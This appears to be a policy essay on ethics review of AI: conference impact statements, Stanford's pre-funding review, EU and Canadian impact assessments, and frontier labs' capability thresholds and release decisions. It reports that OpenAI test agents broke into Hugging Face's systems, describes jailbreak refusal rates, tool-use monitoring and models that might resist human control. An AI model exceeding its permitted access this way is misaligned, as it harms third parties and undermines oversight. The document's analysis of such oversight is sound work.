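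Many authors saw little reason to put more effort into their impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed it had played no part in the decision. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the impact of their research. The sample is small and self-selected, and the rules only partly supported the belief that statements did not count. NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but it had asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate.

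### Whether a flag changes the research

Nishi and colleagues examined what authors do after a reviewer objects. Among almost 48,000 ICLR submissions, they found 2,498 flagged papers, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions by hand. In 217 cases, the authors changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed how they discussed it, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. The authors changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifying details or adding a safety evaluation.

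The researchers also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview took part. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

Some of the 83% who made no substantive change had no real problem to fix. Nishi and colleagues counted every flag, and the NeurIPS figures suggest that many flags are mistaken. Their sample also leaves out accepted papers, where reviewers have the most leverage, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Even so, a 17% rate of substantive change should worry a conference that wants to change research.

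### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University tried moving the review to an earlier stage. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the university's Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must include a statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also give principles for reducing those risks and show how the research design applies them. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

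After the funding programme has chosen proposals on merit, at least two panel members from different fields read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers receive written comments, and the panel may ask them to respond or revise their plans. The programme releases no money until this process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

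In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41. Some of the resulting commitments were substantial. When one team proposed AI tutors that would try to keep students engaged, the panel pointed out that they might focus on students who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The team agreed to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts in educational equity. Other commitments were weak. A team developing a sensor for stress at work satisfied the panel by promising to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper, which would do little to stop an employer from building a version without them.

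Of the 35 lead researchers on the small grants, 23 answered a survey. All 23 said they would use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few people answered, Stanford University's *Ethics Society Review* reports a wide 95% confidence interval, from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few people had applied because of the review. The result is also self-reported, so it can't be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR, where outsiders compared two versions of a paper.

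The review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation. Bias was a concern in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while filling in the form that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team had offered. After consulting policymakers and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel for help. This led the panel to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. The case is better evidence for early review than the survey is, because the concern arose while the tool was still a proposal.

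### A harmless method that improves every model

Suppose a paper presents a training method that lets any language model reach the same performance with 10% less computation. The experiments use no personal data, and the method itself can't deceive or injure anyone. But every developer can adopt it, including those building the most capable models, and they may well use the computation they save to train a more powerful system.

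In 2020, NeurIPS let authors opt out of discussing their work's effects on society if the work was "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". Ashurst and colleagues found this opt-out in 24% of papers on optimisation. The rule is backwards, since a general method can affect far more systems than a specialised one.

Authors who did write an impact statement could say that their contribution was small. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a 2020 paper whose authors argued that misuse was unlikely because their method "does not introduce a radical new capability in machine learning". This is often true of a single paper, but if ten methods each reduce the computing needed by 10% and the savings combine, the total reduction is about 65%. Reviewers compare each step only with the one before, so each looks small, as with the staged release of GPT-2.

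A technical reviewer worried by the paper would have no obvious category to choose on the form. If the paper did reach an ethics reviewer, the usual remedies would not help much. There is no dataset to withdraw, and restricting the code achieves little once the paper has explained the method. The conference could refuse to publish, but to be consistent it would have to reject a large part of the field it serves. Rejecting that work would also mean losing benefits such as lower energy use and access for researchers who cannot afford large computers.

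Stanford comes closer to addressing the problem by asking researchers, on its form, to consider what happens when others build on their work. But Stanford HAI recommends judging a technology in the setting where people will use it, such as a school or hospital, and a general training method has no such setting. Finished models are easier to discuss, and the longest impact statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

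Accepting or rejecting individual papers is therefore a poor way to control general progress in capability. Reviewers could still ask authors to estimate how much a method reduces the cost of training the largest models. The estimate would help whoever has to judge the models built with that method.

### Late review and absent developers

Prunkl and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues, and Nishi and colleagues all consider it a weakness that conference review happens so late. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose confidentially any ethics concerns flagged in earlier reviews, and to say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then reassess it.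 Disclosure would be easier to implement, and it would remove the incentive to resubmit in the hope of a less attentive reviewer. Early submission would do more, but would be a heavy burden for a conference with 20,000 papers.

Neither reform would affect work that nobody submits to a conference, and a company can train, use and sell a model without a conference's approval. At NeurIPS in 2020, 6% of accepted papers had only industry authors and 32% had authors from both industry and universities, but these figures don't measure how much work companies kept private. GPT-3 was presented in a conference paper, but developers now describe their frontier models mainly in system cards, which they publish themselves.

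Defenders of the practice can reply that its main value is in training researchers. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that it could produce a generation used to thinking about consequences, some of whom would choose different projects. They add that researchers may foresee a problem early enough to give regulators more time, which would ease the pacing problem. This could matter even for unpublished work, since people who learn the habit at a university may take it to a company. But Prunkl and colleagues also warn that short statements by people without the relevant expertise could trivialise ethics or create a false sense of security.

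There is little evidence so far for a training effect. In 2021, authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews at NeurIPS, and the Stanford survey asked about one project shortly after its review. The argument justifies asking authors a few serious questions, but it gives no reason to count conference review as a check on frontier developers. A better test would follow researchers for several years and compare their later choices with those of similar colleagues who never went through such a review. Stanford is well placed to run this test, having worked with more than 250 researchers by 2024.

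## Impact assessment before a system is used

The people responsible for a system complete an impact assessment before the system goes live. The assessment starts from the planned use, so they can do one even when a company or public body uses a language model without publishing anything that a conference could review.

A public benefits office might want to offer claimants an assistant built on a language model. People would describe their situation in ordinary words and ask what help they can get. The office would hope that fewer of them miss out on money they are entitled to. The likely harm is that the assistant wrongly tells a carer that their savings disqualify them, and the carer never applies.

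### Five designs

Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The department itself answers about a hundred questions, some about the system's risks and others about safeguards. The risk answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, which puts the system in one of four impact levels. The safeguard answers earn points, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points has its risk score cut by 15%. A benefits system that scored 55% for risk would start at level III, where a human must make the final decision. The 15% cut would move it down to level II, which has no such requirement.

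Adding up a score also lets a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method that avoids this. AI researchers with EU funding rate likelihood and severity for each right separately on a four-level scale, without using numbers or averaging across rights. This is better for spotting a serious problem, but a single score makes it easier to attach automatic consequences, as Canada does.

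Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act provides for a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a methodology called HUDERIA in 2024, which also covers effects on democracy and the rule of law. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published an Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 for public bodies that buy AI systems. ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance to any organisation that wants to assess a system.

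| Design | Trigger | Assessor | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A federal department automates all or part of a decision | The department, with peer review from level II | Required | The level sets the safeguards; level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | First use of a high-risk system by a public body, a private provider of public services, or certain lenders and insurers | The organisation using the system | Public authorities register a summary, with exceptions such as policing | A regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them |
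| HUDERIA | A government or organisation adopts it | The project team, after consulting affected people | Left to the adopter | A plan to reduce the risks |
| UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment | A public body chooses to use it when buying AI | The buyer's team | Recommended where appropriate | Advice to the buyer |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An organisation chooses to use it | The organisation | Left to the organisation | None of its own |

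Canada's design clearly counts as ethical review only at level IV, where someone outside the project has to accept the conclusions, and even there one part of the government is approving the work of another. The other four designs count only if a government adds its own requirement.

### When the European duty begins

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as benefits, employment and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The law's stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the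 AI Act* that most of the Act's transparency duties were not postponed, so the benefits assistant would already have to tell claimants that it is an AI system.

A system already in use before the December 2027 date is exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that launched its assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without a fundamental rights assessment, while an office that launched a month later would need one first. Unfortunately, this gives offices a reason to rush a launch that the rule is meant to make them think through.

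On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment. It will require organisations to use the questionnaire once it is final. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, comments are open until 15 January 2027, and volunteers will try the form on their own systems.

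### Whether the assistant is high-risk

Article 27 covers only high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim as high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. They exempt a chatbot that supplies only facts, such as the claimant's age, as a narrow procedural tool if the case handler checks those facts. A tool that uses anonymised data to match people with support services and pre-fill their applications falls outside the benefits category.

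None of the benefits examples is a chatbot that talks to claimants. The closest comparison is in lending, where the guidelines exclude customer-support systems that explain an application form or tell applicants how their answers might affect their chances. The benefits office could argue that its assistant also only helps people prepare.

That argument is weak if the assistant answers personal questions. When someone enters their income, rent and family situation and asks whether they qualify, an assistant that answers is evaluating their eligibility, whatever the office calls it. A claimant can appeal a case handler's mistaken refusal, but someone who gives up after talking to the assistant has no decision to appeal. The office should treat such an assistant as high-risk, and the final guidelines should say so.

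The Act leaves this classification largely to the company that supplies the system. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed suppliers, users and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. People discussing the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA wants the exemptions read narrowly, because a tool that only sorts or selects information can still affect a decision. Suppliers who claim an exemption must register it, but the Omnibus has reduced the information they must enter. National authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

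### What the benefits office can answer

Suppose the office accepts that its assistant is high-risk. It buys the assistant from a software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model, so the office is the "deployer" and the firm is the "provider". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists the six items the office must cover.

Item (a) is a description of the processes in which the office will use the system, in line with its intended purpose. The office knows whether claimants will use the assistant before or after they apply, and whether case handlers will see the conversations. The provider defines the intended purpose, so the office has to check that its planned use fits that purpose.

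Item (b) is the period and frequency of use, which the office can estimate from its existing phone calls and web traffic. Suppose it expects 100,000 conversations a year.

The office is much better placed than any developer to identify the categories of people likely to be affected, as item (c) requires, because it knows how many claimants are disabled, have trouble reading official letters or speak another language at home. It should also list people who ask on behalf of a relative.

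Item (d), the hardest for the office, is the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account the information the provider supplies. The office can say how a wrong answer would harm a claimant, but it doesn't know how often the model invents a rule, or whether it makes more mistakes in Portuguese than in English. It can test the assistant on old cases with known outcomes. If the assistant made no mistakes in 300 such cases, the true error rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 1,000 misleading conversations a year. If only 30 of the cases were in Portuguese, the error rate for that group could still be nearly 10%. The developer may have tested the model on far more questions, and only the developer knows what went into its training.

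Item (e) concerns human oversight, following the provider's instructions for use. The office can decide who reads a sample of conversations and who may switch the assistant off. But nobody at the office checks the assistant's advice before a claimant at home reads it, so most oversight will happen afterward. The developer decides what records the model's service keeps and what warning signs it reports.

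Under item (f), the office describes what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure. It can promise to reopen claims and backdate payments. But to find the people it misled, it needs the conversations and a record of which model version produced each answer. Only the developer can say how long it will keep an old version available for investigation.

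The software firm may not know the answers to these technical questions either. The Omnibus requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act, and authorities can now fine them for breaking this rule. If the office itself adapted a general-purpose assistant to assess eligibility, it would become the provider. The original provider would then have to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, so the office might still get some of what it needs.

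When the office finishes the assessment, it sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces these rules. Article 27 doesn't require the office to wait for a reply.

The Omnibus also lets the office refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law often requires. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that joins the two assessments, is 64 pages long, which is a good reason to avoid duplication. But a privacy assessment mainly concerns what happens to people's data, so it could miss the case of the carer who never applied, whose data may have been handled perfectly.

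### Where general-purpose models strain the procedure

Article 27 works best for a system that does one thing, such as a program that predicts loan defaults, which has a stated purpose and a measurable error rate. A language model will answer almost any question, and claimants will ask the benefits assistant about debts, eviction and violent partners. The office can instruct the assistant to refuse these questions, but the instruction may fail, and refusing someone in danger could be worse than giving an imperfect answer. The assessment should therefore cover the questions the office can predict as well as those it intends people to ask.

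An assessment can also become outdated when the model is updated. The duty to assess applies to the first use of a system. Afterwards, the office must update its information if it "considers" that something has changed. A developer can replace the model behind an online service overnight, and the office may notice only when the answers get worse, if at all. The test on 300 old cases would then describe a model the office no longer uses. The office could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version and repeating the test before it accepts a new one, much as an ethics committee must approve an amended protocol.

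An agent also makes the description of the process under item (a) unreliable, because it chooses its steps case by case. Suppose the office lets the assistant complete the application, request a payslip from the claimant's employer and ask the landlord for a copy of the lease. Employers and landlords then belong among the affected people in item (c), and the assistant might reveal to an employer that a worker is claiming benefits. The office can list the agent's tools and permissions, but not every sequence in which the agent might use them. A useful assessment would therefore limit the agent's actions, for example by forbidding it to contact anyone without the claimant's consent.

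*Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the EU's draft guidelines address agents. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a new set of codes for the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems. The label "emerging" was already out of date by late 2026, when agents were routinely finishing long software tasks.

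### Assessing the model itself

The EU responds to these difficulties by assessing the most powerful models separately from their uses. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must meet these duties, and one voluntary way to do so is to follow the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

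The Code divides the assessment into five steps:

1. **Identify.** The developer lists the systemic risks that its model could create. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.
2. **Analyse.** For each risk, it gathers outside information, runs evaluations, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Monitoring continues after release.
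3. **Decide on acceptability.** It compares the results with criteria that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. These criteria rest largely on the company's own capability thresholds.
4. **Mitigate.** It adds safeguards, such as filtering training data or restricting access, and protects the model from theft. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not go ahead with release.
5. **Report.** It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and updates it when the risks change materially.

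This handles updates better than Article 27 does, because the organisation that changes the model also assesses it. It covers both what the model can do and what someone intends it for. The developer still decides whether its model's risk is acceptable. The AI Office doesn't approve the report in advance, although it has had enforcement powers since August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the Office used these powers within weeks to question developers.

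The Code tries to offset this self-judgement by dividing responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four roles that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These rules are sensible and familiar from other safety-critical industries, but the people in all four roles can work for a company that loses money if the release is late.

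The benefits office would learn little about its own risks from the model assessment. A developer could show that its model gives no useful help with a biological weapon without knowing whether it explains the savings limit for carers correctly. In principle, the model assessment could cover this kind of error too. If hundreds of public offices rely on one model, a single flaw could mislead claimants across Europe, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes widespread harm to fundamental rights. But the Code does not name such harm among the four risks that every developer must consider, so it is covered only if a developer adds it to the list. The office should ask the developer directly for error rates on questions like its own.

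### What happens in practice

No reliable count of AI impact assessments exists across countries. In the EU, Article 27 does not yet require any, because the duty has not begun. Canada's publication rule makes its assessments easier to find, though a published form shows only what a department wrote before launch.

FRA's interviews, from summer 2024 to early 2025, give the best picture of European practice. None of the interviewed suppliers or users of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also checked for bias. The interviews took place soon after the Act's adoption, when many people were awaiting guidance, and they do not represent every organisation in Europe. Several interviewees thought the Act would help them build better systems. Still, public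 bodies were already using AI on people's benefits and asylum claims, and they did not need Article 27 to know that these people had rights.

Testing did stop one system in Amsterdam. The city built an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, according to 2025 reporting by MIT Technology Review and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city tested the algorithm for bias, corrected what it found and consulted welfare recipients, many of whom opposed the idea. Bias reappeared against different groups in a live pilot, and the city abandoned the project. Smart Check was not a language model, but its pilot revealed a problem that a form completed before launch would have missed, because the bias appeared to be fixed.

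There is much less evidence on whether impact assessments work than there is for conference review, where researchers could compare papers before and after an ethics flag. To find out whether they work, someone would need to collect the drafts and see what organisations changed between the first version and launch. The Commission's trial of its template is a good opportunity to do this.

### Box-ticking and the written record

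Critics worry that impact assessment is a box-ticking exercise. An office that has already signed a contract will rarely conclude that it should not have, and it can complete the form by writing that it will "monitor accuracy" and "ensure human oversight". Some of the people who write guidance share this concern. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* is mainly for public bodies and divides the assessment into five phases. The guide aims at meaningful governance rather than formal compliance, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

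Better forms help only up to a point. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. A longer list could catch a risk the office had overlooked, but it gives a hurried official more boxes to tick. Organisations subject to the duty are also helping to design assessment methods. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a questionnaire and a matrix, which they try on a test case called LoanLens. Seven of the ten researchers work for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They know what a bank can realistically do, but a bank has an interest in a method its own systems can pass.

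Defenders reply that even a dull form creates a record, which can matter later, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scandal. In 2014, government lawyers advised that a plan to calculate welfare debts from averaged annual income did not fit the law. The government went ahead anyway and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The written advice did not prevent this harm, but the royal commission that reported in 2023 could use it to establish what officials had known, which made it much harder for anyone to claim that the problem had been unforeseeable.

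This defence works only if someone outside the office can obtain the record. Under the Omnibus, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can request an assessment through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Claimants would normally see only the public summary. Publishing the full assessment, except for security details and personal data, would let a welfare charity compare the office's predictions with what its own clients report.

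The record must also include a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the assistant gives misleading advice in fewer than one conversation in 200", rather than just a promise to monitor accuracy. Before launch, the office could also write down the error rate at which it would switch the assistant off. Article 27 requires the office to describe what it will do if a risk materialises, but not to name such a limit.

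## Capability thresholds and the decision to release a model

Since 2023, the leading developers of frontier models have set capability thresholds in advance, and their own staff judge whether a model has reached one. This is similar to a benefits office deciding before launch which error rate would make it switch an assistant off, but the thresholds are meant to address far larger harms.

### From a list of harms to a danger line

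In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy of 21 risks in six areas. Some risks concern a model's output, such as discriminatory language, leaked private information and misinformation. Others concern malicious use, misplaced trust in chatbots that seem human, and effects on jobs, the environment and who has access to the technology. A reviewer could use the taxonomy to check whether a team had overlooked a risk, but it did not specify how severe a risk had to be to justify withholding a model.

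*Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) advises people who work with language models to look for bias, protect privacy, track energy use and involve affected communities from the start. It also recommends that every organisation have a review board for new products and research plans.

Frontier developers now ask the narrower question of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability only if staff can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and impossible at that scale or cost without frontier AI.

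These criteria exclude most of the 2021 list. Widespread job losses could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would build up over years, giving governments time to respond. Bias in hiring harms one applicant at a time, and a single model's carbon emissions are too small to count as a catastrophe.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, a month after the Zurich researchers finished their experiment on Reddit. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 had treated persuasion as one of four main risks, and set the top level at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi put this argument to OpenAI's own o3 model and got the response that it was "logically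 coherent but strategically unconvincing". The objection is reasonable, since a problem can need a response from society and still be a reason to delay a release.

System cards cover more than the frameworks do, and they still address some of the older concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health, hallucinations and the safety of users under 18. None of the headings in its first nine sections mentions bias, labour or the environment. OpenAI may still test for bias, but readers can't easily tell from these headings where to find the results.

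Still, the narrower question made review more decisive. Unlike the 2021 taxonomy, a threshold specifies when staff must act and what they may not do until they have acted.

### From risk to release

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how a frontier safety framework works. The company tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each of these three risk domains, staff write a threat model, which describes how the harm could occur, and set two thresholds.

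A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using connected equipment without human help.

Staff then evaluate the model, first using automated tests with preset pass marks and, if necessary, slower studies involving outside experts. They test a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

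If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards before release, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access, and must protect the model from theft. If it is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI then publishes its results and reasoning, redacting what it thinks necessary.

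The Safety Advisory Group is the closest thing to an ethics reviewer in OpenAI's release decisions, but it has much less power than a hospital's review board. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI's standard for release is also vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but there is no numerical threshold. Its first framework had a rule that sounded stricter, under which OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. That rule relied on repeating the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, a method OpenAI later dropped because it considered it flawed. OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately, which is more sensible but makes the final judgement harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness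 Framework*, by ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better but underspecified, because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

### Three companies and a withdrawn pledge

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. That version also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies evidently disagree about whether anyone can define a useful threshold for influence over people's beliefs.

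Anthropic started the practice with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required higher levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic sets public safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on all its deployed models, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained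 free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its staff often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. The US government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety. And a single company could not implement some of the safeguards the policy would eventually require. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

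The last reason supports changing the list of safeguards, but it is a poor reason to drop the pause, because a company that can't build defences against the best-resourced spy agencies alone can still stop training a model. The stronger argument for dropping the pause is that if a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It hoped that governments would be helping by the time the pledge became hard to keep, and when they were not, it withdrew the pledge before having to act on it.

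In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The dispute grew in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the withdrawn pledge among their reasons. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

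The large number of signatures shows how far trust had fallen, but not whether the new policy is less safe. Outsiders should learn more from regular Risk Reports than they did from the old policy. But they have lost a promise they could hold the company to, and the freedom to pause doesn't replace it, because every company already has that freedom.

OpenAI's 2025 framework still requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

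### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply the order to halt in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The 2023 version of the first condition required a model to find and build such exploits "across all software projects", a much harder test.

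On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it found a way to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web file, and a way to gain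 full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending the network, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so the test did not measure whether they work. The result supports OpenAI's rating, but it came three months after the release.

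Because of the rating, OpenAI paused uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, so OpenAI also relies on separate programs to detect and block misuse.

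The best-known pause instead followed a security breach. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the break-in involved another unreleased model, not Astra. Since Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the model involved was below the Critical threshold.

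Development of Astra never stopped completely. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and evaluation continued under the new rules while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had confirmed the rating. This may be consistent with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework describes safeguards in detail only for High models, so outsiders had no published standard for Critical models to compare with what OpenAI did.

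OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still planning that update. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

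The rating therefore delayed Astra and limited who could use its most dangerous abilities, but it did not stop OpenAI from creating those abilities or selling access to them. In November the company introduced a specialised model for finding exploitable flaws, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a tool for defenders. That may well be the right policy, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, but it means a Critical rating works more as a set of conditions on release than as a ban.

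### Testing the argument for thresholds

The case for thresholds assumes that severe harm requires dangerous capability, that developers can measure that capability in time, and that they will act on the result. If any of these assumptions is false, a model can cause a catastrophe even though its developer has a framework.

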